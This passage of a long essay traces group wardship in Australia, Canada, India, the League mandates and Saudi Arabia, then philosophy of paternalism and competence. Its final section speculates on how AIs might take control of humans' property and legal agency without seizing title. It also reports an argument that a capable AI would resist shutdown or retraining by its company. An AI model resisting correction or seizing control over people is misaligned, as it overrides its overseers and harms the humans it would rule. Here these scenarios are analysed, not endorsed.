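Namatjira then went to Australia's highest court, the High Court. His best argument was that Raberaba was not legally a ward, which would mean there had been no crime. The Administrator had declared more than 15,000 people wards at once, without warning Raberaba or looking into his case. In *Namatjira v Raabe* (1959), the judges accepted these facts but ruled against Namatjira. Chief Justice Owen Dixon admitted that the section, read in isolation, might seem to require individual hearings. He concluded that it did not, because wards could appeal afterwards, the ordinance replaced older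 laws that had covered Aboriginal people as a group, and the status was "protective in its nature". He also thought lawmakers would not have given the head of a government the job of investigating each person.

Dixon was probably right about what the lawmakers intended, but his reasoning is a poor defence of the procedure. A right of appeal is of little use to someone in the bush who has not heard that he is a ward, and only a hearing could have shown whether Raberaba needed protection.

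Namatjira served two months at the Papunya reserve. Afterwards he showed no interest in painting, and he died of a heart attack in August 1959, according to *From ward of the state to Australian citizen*. His lawyers had planned to challenge the whole ordinance on behalf of his sons and two other wards, but dropped the plan when his appeal failed.

Exemption gave Namatjira a white man's rights on condition that he did not share them with his relatives and friends. The ordinance listed "personal associations" among the grounds for wardship, so a man's living among his own people could count as evidence that he needed a guardian.

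### Removed children and stolen wages

In several parts of Australia, the chief protector was the legal guardian of Aboriginal children and could take a child without proving neglect in court. Officials particularly looked for children of mixed descent, whom they hoped to absorb into the white population. A national inquiry concluded in 1997 that, from about 1910 to 1970, authorities had removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from their families. Western Australia's *WA Stolen Generations Redress Scheme* now offers A$85,000 to each surviving person removed in the state before July 1972.

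Workers have also claimed wages they never received. SBS's *Indigenous workers in Queensland receive $190m stolen wages settlement* describes the class action that Hans Pearson led for people who worked under Queensland's controls between 1939 and 1972. The state agreed in 2019 to pay A$190 million, including costs. By September 2021 the administrators had paid out A$135.8 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pearson v State of Queensland (No 3)* (2023). That was about A$12,400 for each of 10,907 workers, only 30 per cent of whom were alive when payments began. In 2023 the court let the administrators give the remainder to surviving workers in Australia, because dividing it among everyone would have provided only about A$59 each.

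Rowe's *Court approves $180m settlement for unpaid wages* (2026) reports that Western Australia could withhold up to 75 per cent of an Aboriginal worker's wages. The state had previously paid reparations to 1,276 people, an average of A$2,000 each based on the total in the Commonwealth Law Conference's *Class Actions* (2025). Mervyn Street, an artist who says he began work on cattle stations at about ten and received no wages until his thirties, then sued on behalf of people who had worked there between 1936 and 1972. In 2023 the state apologised in parliament and agreed to pay up to A$180.4 million. This allows A$16,500 for each eligible worker before some legal costs are deducted, so a stockman who worked unpaid for ten years would get less than A$1,650 for each year.

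Murphy (2024), the judge in *Street v State of Western Australia*, approved the settlement but called it "nowhere near full compensation". He thought the workers might well lose at trial, partly because the state could argue that they had sued too late. That was a sensible reason to accept the money, but it does the state no credit, because its own laws controlled where these people lived and who held their pay while the deadlines were running. According to the WA Government's *Aboriginal Stolen Wages Class Action*, the court appointed an administrator in December 2024 to start deciding claims once the time for appeals ended in February 2025.

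A third settlement, worth up to A$202 million, covers the Northern Territory. Deloitte's *Sixth Report of the Administrator in accordance with the Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2026) counts 8,240 eligible workers there, of whom 7,037 had died. Final payments began in February 2026.

### Canada's price for leaving

Canada offered Native people a way out of wardship that very few wanted. Under an 1857 law, an Indian man could become "enfranchised" if he could read and write English or French, had no debts and was of good character. He gained a settler's civil rights and a plot of reserve land. In exchange, he, his wife and his children lost their legal status as Indians. The Indian Act of 1876 kept the scheme, but only about 250 people had been enfranchised by 1920.

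Officials concluded that they had to push Native people into enfranchisement. For a few years, the 1876 act had automatically enfranchised anyone who earned a university degree or became a lawyer or clergyman, so a Mohawk student lost his status by qualifying as a doctor. From 1920 to 1922, and again from 1933 to 1951, the government could enfranchise people who had not asked for it. Until 1985, a woman also lost her status if she married a man without status, whatever her abilities.

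Passing the test separated people from their families, as Namatjira's exemption had. Capable people therefore had good reason not to apply, so the low numbers are not a measure of how many Native people could have managed their own affairs.

### Disqualified landowners in India

British India made wards of some of its richest subjects. From 1793 in Bengal, and later in other provinces, official bodies called Courts of Wards ran the estates of landowners whom the government had disqualified from managing them. These included children, people with mental illness, and women unless the government judged them competent. Some later laws added men whose extravagance or debts threatened their estates. Strictly speaking, only the rule about women made wards of a whole group, since officials disqualified most men individually.

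A disqualified raja kept his title, his house and an allowance from his own rents, but he could not mortgage a field, and officials chose his manager and often his son's school. Many estates benefited. The court paid off debts while keeping creditors away, and some landowners asked to be disqualified to save their land. The government wanted its land tax on time and loyal landlords in the countryside, so unlike the buyers of English wardships, it had a reason to keep estates solvent.

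These wards were comfortable and often better off than their creditors would have left them, but they had no say in running the villages they officially owned. Most of the system ended when independent India abolished the great estates in the 1950s, so many families lost the land instead of regaining control of it.

### Whole countries under tutelage

After the First World War, the victors divided Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces among themselves as "mandates". The Covenant of the League of Nations described their inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and put them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". Britain, France and the other guardians sent yearly reports to a commission in Geneva. The commission could ask questions but could not visit, and inhabitants had to submit complaints about their government through that same government.

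Iraq was the only mandate that the League released after an examination. In 1931 the commission asked for a stable government that could keep order, defend its borders, fund itself and provide fair courts. Some members doubted that Iraq would protect its minorities, but Britain vouched for it. The examination depended largely on Britain's word, though Britain wanted to end its guardianship and had already secured air bases in Iraq by treaty. Iraq became independent in October 1932, and its army massacred Assyrian villagers the following August.

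South Africa, by contrast, wanted to stay in South West Africa. It ignored the UN General Assembly's decision to end its mandate in 1966, and the territory became independent, as Namibia, only in 1990.

### Saudi women after 2019

Until 2019, a Saudi woman of any age needed a male guardian's permission to get a passport or travel abroad. The guardian was usually her father or husband, but he could be her son. Decrees in August 2019 let women over 21 get passports and travel on their own, register births and divorces, and be the legal head of a household.

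The Personal Status Law of 2022 wrote much of the remaining guardianship into statute. A woman must consent to her marriage, but a male guardian still concludes the contract. A judge can replace a guardian who unreasonably refuses. A wife can lose her right to financial support if she refuses to live in her husband's home or travel with him and has no excuse the law accepts.

Saudi women had campaigned against guardianship for years. Loujain al-Hathloul, one of the best-known campaigners, was in prison when the government granted part of what she had asked for. The government also wanted more women in paid work, and the share of women in the labour force roughly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Women gained real freedom, but it was granted by decree, and they have no national elections in which to defend it.

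### Why group wardship ended

Guardians of whole peoples usually promised to release them when they were ready, but wardship did not generally end that way. Few wards left by passing the tests. Canada enfranchised about four people a year, and the Northern Territory had six exempt people for its 15,711 wards. Lack of ability was seldom the obstacle. Chief Justice Marshall, for example, had accepted in 1831 that the Cherokees could govern themselves. Evidence of competence mattered more as an argument that allies could use, because it was embarrassing to deny a vote to a man who had fought in the Second World War, as Frank Harrison of Arizona had. Iraq is the best example of a people that won release by passing a test, and it needed Britain's help.

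Political pressure explains much more. Because voters could not be wards, the Northern Territory's system depended on keeping Aboriginal people off the electoral roll. They gained the vote in the early 1960s, and according to WordDisk, the ordinance then lost its force. The government replaced it in September 1964. Without the vote, the wards had relied on strikes, Aboriginal organisations, and white allies in unions and churches. Foreign opinion also helped. Namatjira's sentence brought Australia bad publicity abroad, and Racism No Way's *Concern over treatment of ‘non-Whites’* notes that the territory's employment rules for wards went against an international labour convention.

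Ending the controls caused some hardship. When an industrial ruling gave Aboriginal stockmen equal pay from late 1968, many cattle stations dismissed them and told their families to leave. The stockmen were entitled to the wages, but they also needed land or other work, just as the Menominee had needed their forest and their hospital.

Colonial peoples went further and got rid of the competence test. On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, the United States and Australia. Under the resolution's third paragraph, a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

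The timing suggests that the United Nations changed its principles only after former colonies had gained power there. Seventeen countries, sixteen of them African, had joined that autumn. Most had just stopped being colonies, and they voted to abolish a test that others had used against them. The resolution by itself did little to make a determined guardian give up control. Portugal kept its African colonies until wars there helped bring down its government in 1974.

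Nauru is better evidence that abandoning the test made a difference. Only about 3,000 Nauruans lived on this Pacific island, which Australia governed and mined for phosphate. They could not have fought Australia, and under the old standards few people would have called so small a place ready to govern itself. Australia offered to resettle them, but they refused and became independent in 1968. Other countries supported them at the United Nations, but those countries no longer had to prove that Nauru was prepared before demanding its independence.

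The Saudi government seems to have reformed guardianship mainly because the old rules had become expensive. Women's competence doesn't explain the reforms very well, since Saudi women had been qualified doctors for decades. Nor does protest, since the government was jailing the protesters while it made the reforms.

Defenders of the competence test could point to the Congo, which became independent from Belgium in June 1960 with fewer than thirty university graduates. The army mutinied within a week and the richest province broke away. The Congolese suffered terribly from their lack of preparation, but Belgium had controlled their schools for half a century, so it is doubtful that more time under Belgium would have helped. A drawback of the resolution is that it also rules out a short delay by an honest guardian who wants to train more judges. It is still a good rule, because every colonial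 power claimed to be that guardian and the ward had no way to check.

The UN committee on disability interprets Article 12 in much the same spirit, rejecting competence tests for individuals. The case for rejecting such tests is stronger for peoples than for individuals, some of whom, such as a woman in a coma, cannot choose anyone to act for them. Even in a country with very few schools, some adults can govern and the others can choose them.

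## Does greater ability give anyone the right to decide for others?

In 1960 Belgian officials almost certainly knew more about running a treasury than most Congolese did, but the United Nations held that this gave Belgium no right to stay. A Maine court, however, may give the electrician's daughter control of his money because she can manage it and he can't. Philosophers have long disagreed about why greater ability should count in the second case but not the first, and a few have thought it should count in both.

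### The case for the guardian

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The crew fight over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation, and they call the one man who understands the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thought democracies treated wise people the same way. He saw ruling as a skill, like navigation or medicine, and few passengers would want to settle a ship's course by a vote. To guard against bad rulers, he proposed that his guardians train until they were fifty and own no private property. The Court of Wards, by contrast, sold wardships to bidders, most of whom wanted to profit from them.

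Robert Dahl set out this argument in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) before rejecting it. His character Aristos says that rulers must know what is good for people, want to bring it about, and know how to do so. Aristos argues that few people meet all three conditions, so those few should rule. He can also point out that democrats already accept a competence test, because they do not let children vote, and so disagree with him only about where to draw the line.

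In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may not restrict an adult's freedom for that adult's own good. He excluded children from this rule and, for the same reason, what he called backward societies. He wrote that despotism was legitimate "in dealing with barbarians, provided the end be their improvement". Mill had recently retired after 35 years at the East India Company, which had governed much of India.

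Mill's principle applied once people could improve through free and equal discussion. That is a low standard, and many peoples whom governments treated as wards already met it. The Cherokees had a written constitution in 1827 and a newspaper the next year. But Mill gave a subject people no way to prove that they met the standard, so in practice the despot decided whether they did.

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) makes a more modern case for coercion. Psychologists have found that nearly everyone makes predictable mistakes, such as neglecting the distant future and underestimating risks to themselves. A woman who smokes but wants to see her grandchildren grow up is choosing badly by her own standards. Conly would therefore ban cigarettes. She argues that such a ban must serve people's own long-term ends, work in practice, do more good than harm and be the most efficient way to get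 the result.

Legislators make mistakes too, but Conly can reply that they decide calmly and with expert advice, while the smoker decides with a packet in her hand. This is plausible for cigarettes, but it gives little support to guardianship. Evidence that everyone is bad at resisting temptation is no reason to put any particular person in charge of others. A cigarette ban also applies to the legislators, and the smoker keeps her house, her bank account and her vote.

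### Dahl's answer to Aristos

Dahl denied that anyone has the knowledge Aristos needs. An engineer may be able to estimate that a dam will save 200 lives over a century and force 3,000 people to move. She can't determine from engineering whether that exchange is fair, and nobody has established a science of morals that could settle the question. Even a technical choice usually involves deciding how much risk to accept.

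Dahl also doubted that knowledgeable people would stay virtuous once they had power that nobody could take away. He accepted that people sensibly leave many decisions to experts. But a patient who follows her doctor's advice is still free to change doctors, a choice Plato's citizens do not have with their guardians.

The argument about moral knowledge is much stronger against guardians of a whole people than against a guardian of one adult. The electrician's daughter doesn't need a theory of the good life to see that her father should not pay a roofer three times for one repair. The argument about power also applies to her, which is why she has to file accounts.

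### Kant on learning to walk

Immanuel Kant's essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) uses *Unmündigkeit*, the German word for a child's legal minority, to describe the state of people who let others think for them. He wrote that their guardians first make them stupid and keep them in a baby-walker, then warn them that walking alone is dangerous. Kant thought the danger was small, since they would learn to walk after a few falls.

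If Kant is right, guardianship may cause a ward's incompetence, which would make that incompetence a poor justification for it. The Supreme Court came close to admitting this in *Kagama*, when it based federal power on a weakness that the federal government had largely caused. Adults under guardianship face a similar problem, because they get worse at tasks like paying bills when they never do them.

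Kant's image of people learning to walk after a few falls doesn't fit dementia. The Florida widow would learn nothing from a few falls and might break her hip. Kant also didn't apply the idea consistently. In 1797 he argued that women and servants should not vote because they depended on other people, which is very close to the reasoning he had mocked.

### Feinberg and the unsafe bridge

Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, turned this into a general rule. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it needs to stop them temporarily to find out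 whether it is. Under this rule, the bystander must let the man cross if he knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to.

Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which means stopping someone who is not competent or not choosing voluntarily, from hard paternalism, which means overruling someone who is both competent and choosing voluntarily. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year. Suppose a friend hides her car keys before the next concert. He may be right about the danger to her hearing, but on Feinberg's view he is not entitled to decide how much her hearing is worth to her.

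The man on the bridge will probably thank his rescuer, but a woman with dementia will not thank someone who stops her from spending her own money. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) says that we can justify this to ourselves "but not *to her*". He would drop the sharp distinction between hard and soft paternalism and weigh the harm, the person's own values, her abilities and the intrusion on her freedom together. Doctors and judges may already do this without admitting it. According to *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, they agree that some seriously irrational refusals should not stand. But they are reluctant to say they are overruling a competent patient, so they distort the meaning of competence. Pope, in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, openly accepts overruling competent people, but only if seven conditions are met.

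This is more honest than calling every foolish patient incompetent. Still, Feinberg's rule has the practical advantage of requiring a would-be guardian to prove something about the other person's state of mind, not just that he would choose better. A guardian who may weigh everything together will usually decide in favour of his own opinion.

### Nora's macaroons

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it badly. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, lets her do nearly anything she likes except eat macaroons. But her comfortable life depends on his staying fond of her, so she has to keep him happy.

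Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a more traditional view of freedom, reply that freedom depends on the probability of interference, so Nora has lost no options if Torvald is certain never to interfere. They have a point about options, but Nora has also lost her standing as Torvald's equal. She has to ask, charm and conceal, while he can do as he likes.

Pettit's argument allows for some guardians. He objects to power that its subjects cannot control, so a guardian dominates a ward less if the guardian's powers are narrow and the ward can get an independent judge to overrule the guardian. The widow would be freer under a strict guardian supervised by an attentive judge than under an indulgent one whom nobody supervises.

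### Wikler's question

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), the American philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether ordinary adults could justify restricting the freedom of people with what is now called a mild intellectual disability. If greater intelligence justifies this, a gifted minority could use the same argument to restrict the freedom of ordinary adults.

The answer depends on which kind of incapacity matters. On a relative view, a person is incompetent compared with someone who would decide better. On a threshold view, a task requires a certain level of ability, and everyone who has it is equally entitled to decide, even if others have much more.

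Suppose four people take an invented test of financial reasoning, and each wants to borrow $5,000. For the relative view, assume that a gap of at least 40 points lets the higher scorer decide for the lower scorer. On the threshold view, an ordinary loan requires a score of 70. The last column is for a more complicated loan, which requires 110.

| Borrower | Score | Relative view | Threshold view, ordinary loan | Threshold view, complicated loan |
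|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | Cara or Dev may decide for her | Needs a guardian | Needs a guardian |
| Ben | 75 | Dev may decide for him | Decides for himself | Needs a guardian |
| Cara | 100 | Dev may decide for her | Decides for herself | Needs a guardian |
| Dev | 150 | Decides for himself | Decides for himself | Decides for himself |

Under both views, Ann needs someone to decide for her about the ordinary loan, but the views differ on Ben and Cara. On the relative view, Cara may decide for Ann until Dev moves to town, and then Dev may decide for both of them, even though Cara has not changed. Dev would lose his independence in turn if a person or machine with a score of 190 arrived. Raising the required gap to 60 would free Cara from Dev, but there is no good reason to prefer 60 to 40.

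On the threshold view, Dev's arrival is irrelevant because his extra 80 points are more than the threshold requires. He may be able to find Cara a loan that costs $100 less, and he can tell her about it, but he still has no right to sign for her.

Ordinary adults have an obvious interest in believing the threshold view, because it puts the line just below them and lets them restrict people like Ann without fearing that people like Dev will restrict them. The view is clearly true for some tasks, since a chess champion crosses the road no better than anyone else. But someone with Dev's ability probably would choose better loans and medical treatment than Cara, so the view can't depend on extra ability making no difference. Den Hartogh points out that whether a person has enough ability is a moral judgement, even though how much they have is a matter of fact. The judgement that Cara has enough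 is reasonable because a right to decide has to include a right to make some mistakes. If she kept the right to decide only while she chose as well as Dev, she would in effect be carrying out his decisions.

### Who decides how hard life should be?

In the last column of the table, Ben and Cara have become incompetent because lenders wrote a more complicated contract, which is a serious problem for the threshold view. Wikler returned to this difficulty in a chapter of *Human Enhancement*, which Hanson (2009) quotes at length in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities often do not seem slow on certain farms but become so when they move to the city. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and those who cannot cope lose rights for their own protection. He then asks whether people with enhanced intelligence could take rights away from the rest of us in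 the same way, and answers, "In a word: yes."

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) disagrees, arguing that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the incompetent but does not let enhanced people restrict those of normal ability. This principle is right as long as tasks stay about as hard as they are now. It protects Cara less if enhanced people redesign loans, leases and medical forms for themselves, because she may then really be unable to use them safely.

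Societies can also make tasks easier. Some countries send taxpayers a completed return to check, so filing taxes there takes much less skill. Suppose a bank with 1,000 customers replaces its loan agreement with one plain page and gives borrowers a week to cancel. If this costs each customer $5 a year and lets 20 more people borrow without a guardian, the total is $5,000 a year, or $250 for each of the 20, which is less than two hours of a guardian's time at $150 an hour.

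Most people would think the bank should make the change. But simpler contracts may leave out options that abler customers want, and a woman in a coma could not understand even the simplest one. How far the bank should simplify is a question of fairness between people who find a task easy and people who find it hard. If 980 of the bank's customers were like Dev, Ben and Cara might be among the 20 asking for the plain page.

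The threshold may also depend on how dangerous the decision is. Den Hartogh thinks it reasonable to require more ability for a riskier choice. Critics object that a patient might then count as competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it. He replies that a patient who lacks the authority to refuse also lacks the authority to accept. That is a useful safeguard against doctors who question only refusals, but it doesn't stop a guardian from exaggerating the risks to raise the threshold.

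A single threshold for competence may not be enough. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. A clinic now offers him the choice of giving plasma instead, and he can't remember the difference long enough to compare them. A widely used medical test would therefore find him unable to consent even to giving blood, which seems absurd. But Medhi also has leukaemia and believes that an early drug trial, designed to measure toxicity, will cure him, so it would be negligent to let him join on his consent alone.

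They separate two rights that usually go together. Medhi can give valid consent if he is still capable of valuing things, as he values helping others. To have a claim against interference for his own good, he must also be capable of being responsible for his decisions, which is more demanding. His carers could then accept his consent to giving blood but keep him out of the trial. Both rights depend on what Medhi himself can do, so Dev's higher score is irrelevant. But being responsible for a decision presumably requires understanding it, so harder tasks could still make Cara lose her claim against interference.

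Somebody also has to decide whether people must prove they are competent or are presumed to be. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, would grant people a right to be left alone once they demonstrate competence. This gives great power to whoever writes the test, as Native Americans found when the test was "the average white man". Den Hartogh prefers to presume that adults are competent until there is a reason for doubt, partly because people can't otherwise treat one another as equals.

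A threshold protects ordinary adults only if they keep some control over how hard their society's tasks are. Failing a task does not disqualify anyone from discussing it. Ann cannot manage an ordinary loan, but she can say which part of the form confused her. So the vote should be among the last powers a society takes from anyone. Votes alone won't protect a small minority, so Ann also needs a legal right to a simpler form if the cost is reasonable.

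### If the guardian is kind and right

If a guardian were completely honest, incorruptible, and knew what would be best for each ward, several arguments against guardianship would no longer apply, including Dahl's warning about power and Mill's claim that when society interferes in personal conduct, it usually does so wrongly. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin argues that such appeals to good results can create a presumption against interference but cannot rule it out absolutely. Dahl's doubts about moral knowledge would also no longer apply if the guardian had that knowledge, though wards would find it hard to tell such a guardian from one who merely thinks they have it.

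Part of Kant's argument still holds. A kind guardian's wards may become helpless, without the guardian intending it, because they have no decisions left to practise making. Mill made this point in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he predicted that a good despot's subjects would be "a mentally passive people". The argument depends on how people actually respond, and a guardian who is right about everything would see the danger and leave them plenty of decisions. The argument therefore limits what a good guardian may do, but it doesn't show that there shouldn't be one.

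Pettit's objection still holds as long as the guardian's power is unchecked, because wards would be free only as long as someone else allowed it. Feinberg's holds in full, because it rests on the choice being Fatima's, not on her being right about her ears. The threshold view also holds, because it already includes the assumption that Dev would choose better than Cara.

The best reply on the guardian's behalf comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has reason to accept someone's authority if obeying will help her do what she already has reason to do. A sailor who wants to avoid the rocks should obey a good navigator. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Few people, for example, would let even an infallible adviser choose their spouse.

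The exception leaves many decisions to the guardian, including those about pensions, diets and most contracts. But a ward who can see that the guardian is reliable can follow the advice herself. The guardian needs the power to overrule her only when she understands the advice and rejects it. David Estlund, an American political philosopher, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone is entitled to give orders because he knows more. Superior ability therefore gives the guardian a good reason to advise, and sometimes to step in for a person who cannot understand the advice, as the bystander does at the bridge.

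Respecting refusals in this way can lead to deaths, as it probably did when C refused dialysis. A guardian who could overrule her might have given her many more years, and she might even have been glad of them. Anyone who thinks the judge was right to leave the choice to her has to accept that loss.

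## Could AIs respect human property and still take away human legal agency?

No AI today legally owns property or holds a guardian's power over anyone, so any account of how AIs would treat human owners is speculation. The most hopeful account relies on property rights, but a ward also has property rights, and they do not give her the power to make decisions.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines a future in which AIs do all the useful work and humans live on dividends, interest and rent. The AIs have lasting goals, earn wages, make contracts and own things. Humans own land, shares and companies, but not the AIs. The AIs could easily take everything, but Assadi thinks they would leave human property alone because theft on that scale would make their own property less safe.

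### Why nobody robs Alaska

Assadi expects AIs to oppose taking humans' property because they would see that they might be next. He compares humans to Alaskans, whose state has roughly $1 trillion of property, excluding what the federal government owns. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war over it. Each person in those states would gain about $3,000. Assadi accepts that affection for Alaskans is part of the reason nobody proposes this, but he thinks the main reason is that people in Oregon would see the same risk to themselves. They would stop investing, and soon there would be little left to buy with the stolen money.

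Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot have caused all of the decline, but it surely made it worse.

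Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan, but a brilliant AI is not in the same position as an idle human, so working AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the best. The A AIs are useful now, but better models will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings like humans. If they help to rob the idle today, they set a rule that will later apply to them. C AIs may never become obsolete, but they still need the others to work. If the A and B AIs feared being robbed next, they might strike, or wreck their own computers before anyone could seize them.

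This is a good reply as long as AIs keep improving and there are many kinds of them. Assadi accepts that it fails if one AI quickly overtakes everybody else, since that AI would not need anyone's cooperation. He thinks the most likely cause is a rapid loop in which AIs improve their own software, and he gives that a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

There is some evidence against the argument. Filan pointed out that people who expect AIs to become powerful could set a good example by sparing weaker creatures, but most of those he knows still eat meat. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect anyone's rights in return and that few people have thought about the matter yet.

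Filan also worried about a chain reaction, in which one AI seizing some human property makes the next seizure more tempting. If each AI independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing property, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 20 AIs and about 63 per cent with 200. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought AIs might police one another.

Assadi adds the condition that both sides must begin in the same system of property. Amazon could crush a man selling ice cream on the beach, who understands almost nothing about how Amazon works, but it leaves his cart alone because both started out under the same law. British settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians had no law in common, and the settlers killed most of the Tasmanians. He therefore wants AIs to gain property rights early, while they still need to work with people.

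He told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery was perhaps 5 to 10 per cent if the world followed his advice and maybe twice that if it did not. He did not derive these numbers from a model. They also leave out wardship, since a world of comfortable humans who owned shares but could not sell them would count as neither extinction nor slavery.

### Trading with human workers

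*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article by Salib and Goldstein, also proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, but for a different reason. They expect companies to shut down or retrain any AI whose goals differ from the company's, and they expect a capable AI to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. A treaty not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

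But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which humans supply computing power in return for a cancer cure. In the article's model, which uses invented payoffs, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 points and each completed trade is worth 3. Trading is therefore the better choice once the two sides expect at least 1,667 trades.

The main difference between this model and Assadi's is that this one works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might stay employable even if AIs were better at every job. An AI short of computer chips, for example, could pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But people also need energy, so an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve.

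This argument may protect legal agency no better than Assadi's, because an employer doesn't necessarily need workers who can sign their own contracts. In Queensland, Aboriginal stockmen worked for wages for decades while a protector could cancel their permits and order employers to pay him instead. An AI could likewise hire human technicians through a guardian that signed for them and kept their pay. Trade would give the AI a reason to keep them fit for work, but it would not need to let them choose their employer or spend their wages.

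### Taking control without taking title

When a court finds a Florida widow incapable, her house stays in her name, her creditors can still collect, and her children can still inherit. Property owners in other states don't become alarmed and sell their shares. Assadi's argument depends on other owners being alarmed when AIs take human property, but if AIs took control of it through findings of incapacity, those owners might not see it as theft.

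Ordinary guardianship suggests that taking away one person's legal agency causes little alarm among others, even when they could be next. People know they may one day have dementia and lose control of their money, yet hardly anyone stops saving because of it. They accept the risk because they see guardianship as protection and because courts impose it on one person at a time. Seizing Alaska would not look like protection, and it would affect many people at once.

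The Osage are a better test, since officials treated them as a group. They legally owned their oil, yet the government withheld most of the income of adults without a certificate of competency. This did not seem to damage oil companies' confidence in property, since in the same years they bid more than a million dollars for single leases on Osage land. The companies trusted their leases, and white landowners knew that they would not need a certificate.

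Assadi could fairly answer that the Osage came into the American property system from outside, under pressure, and so never met his condition. But English wives did meet it, since they grew up in the same families and under the same law as the men who made the rules. England was already one of the safest places in the world to invest before Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882, yet until then a husband controlled his wife's land, collected its rents and owned most of her other property, unless her family had protected it with a trust.

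Assadi uses British India to show that even conquerors seldom take everything, but the example also counts against his argument. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, but the same government ran the estates of many disqualified landowners through its Courts of Wards.

### Who would be next?

Assadi's defenders can argue that AIs would fear a finding of incapacity just as they would fear theft. An A AI that expects better models to surpass it should oppose any law that takes control of property away from the less able. This argument is right about a functional test, such as one that disqualified everyone who could not follow a contract written by C AIs, because the A AIs might soon fail that test themselves.

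The argument is much less convincing about a status test. Adults have all been children, and most expect to grow old, so they have some reason to care how the law treats children and old people. No AI has been or will ever become human. An AI can become idle and outdated, but a law that applied only to humans would still not cover it. An AI could support such a law without risk to itself, as long as it trusted other AIs not to widen the category later.

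Weaker AIs might also be upgraded so that they pass a functional test. Filan thinks AIs will probably be easier to upgrade than people, since their designers can plan for it. Assadi suggested that people might be upgraded too, perhaps by copying their minds into computers. If that ever became possible, people might still refuse so large a change when all they wanted was to keep an ordinary right, such as having a bank account. Canada asked Native men to give up their legal status in return for a settler's rights, and hardly any of them applied.

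Another reply is that a world with many kinds of AI has no obvious line between "them" and "us". Assadi expects organisations that mix humans and AIs, and doubts that all the AIs would take the same side. An AI that manages money for human clients might defend them to keep their business. But it would also be the natural choice as their guardian, and it would then lose that reason to defend them because they could not leave. Many of the businessmen who became guardians in Osage County already sold goods to the Osage.

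A law could also take away humans' legal agency without mentioning humans. The Northern Territory's wardship law never mentioned Aboriginal people, only people who could not vote. A law that required every owner to check and confirm a trade within a second would look like a functional test, but it would disqualify all humans and probably no AIs, however many kinds of AI there were.

The best reply is that humans will have time to protect their legal agency. Assadi expects AIs to become better than people at some tasks long before others, so that people and AIs work side by side for years. During that time, people could write into their constitutions that no adult loses legal capacity without an individual hearing before a human judge, under a standard tied to ordinary human ability. They could also keep the vote for themselves, since Salib and Goldstein think peace probably does not require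 giving AIs political rights.

A constitutional right would help, and people would give up little by establishing it early. But Lone Wolf's people had a treaty that protected their land, and Congress broke it once nobody could stop it. A constitutional right is more secure than that treaty was, but only while humans have some power over those who enforce it. People would have to act before the danger seemed real to them, during the same years they were getting used to letting AIs decide things.

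### A standard that keeps rising

Daniel Wikler feared that enhanced people would make society too complicated for ordinary adults. AIs could do the same without intending any harm. Suppose they mostly trade with one another and rewrite the standard lease to suit themselves, so that rent changes every minute with the price of electricity and the lease has 40,000 linked conditions. A judge asks a human tenant to explain what she is signing, and she cannot. The judge correctly finds that she fails the usual functional test, although neither she nor the test has changed.

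American law already keeps adults out of some contracts for their own protection. Companies can sell many private investments only to "accredited investors", who usually need an income above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million, not counting their home. Everyone else keeps full legal capacity but cannot buy those investments. Regulators set the $200,000 figure in 1982 and have never raised it, so inflation has let far more people qualify.

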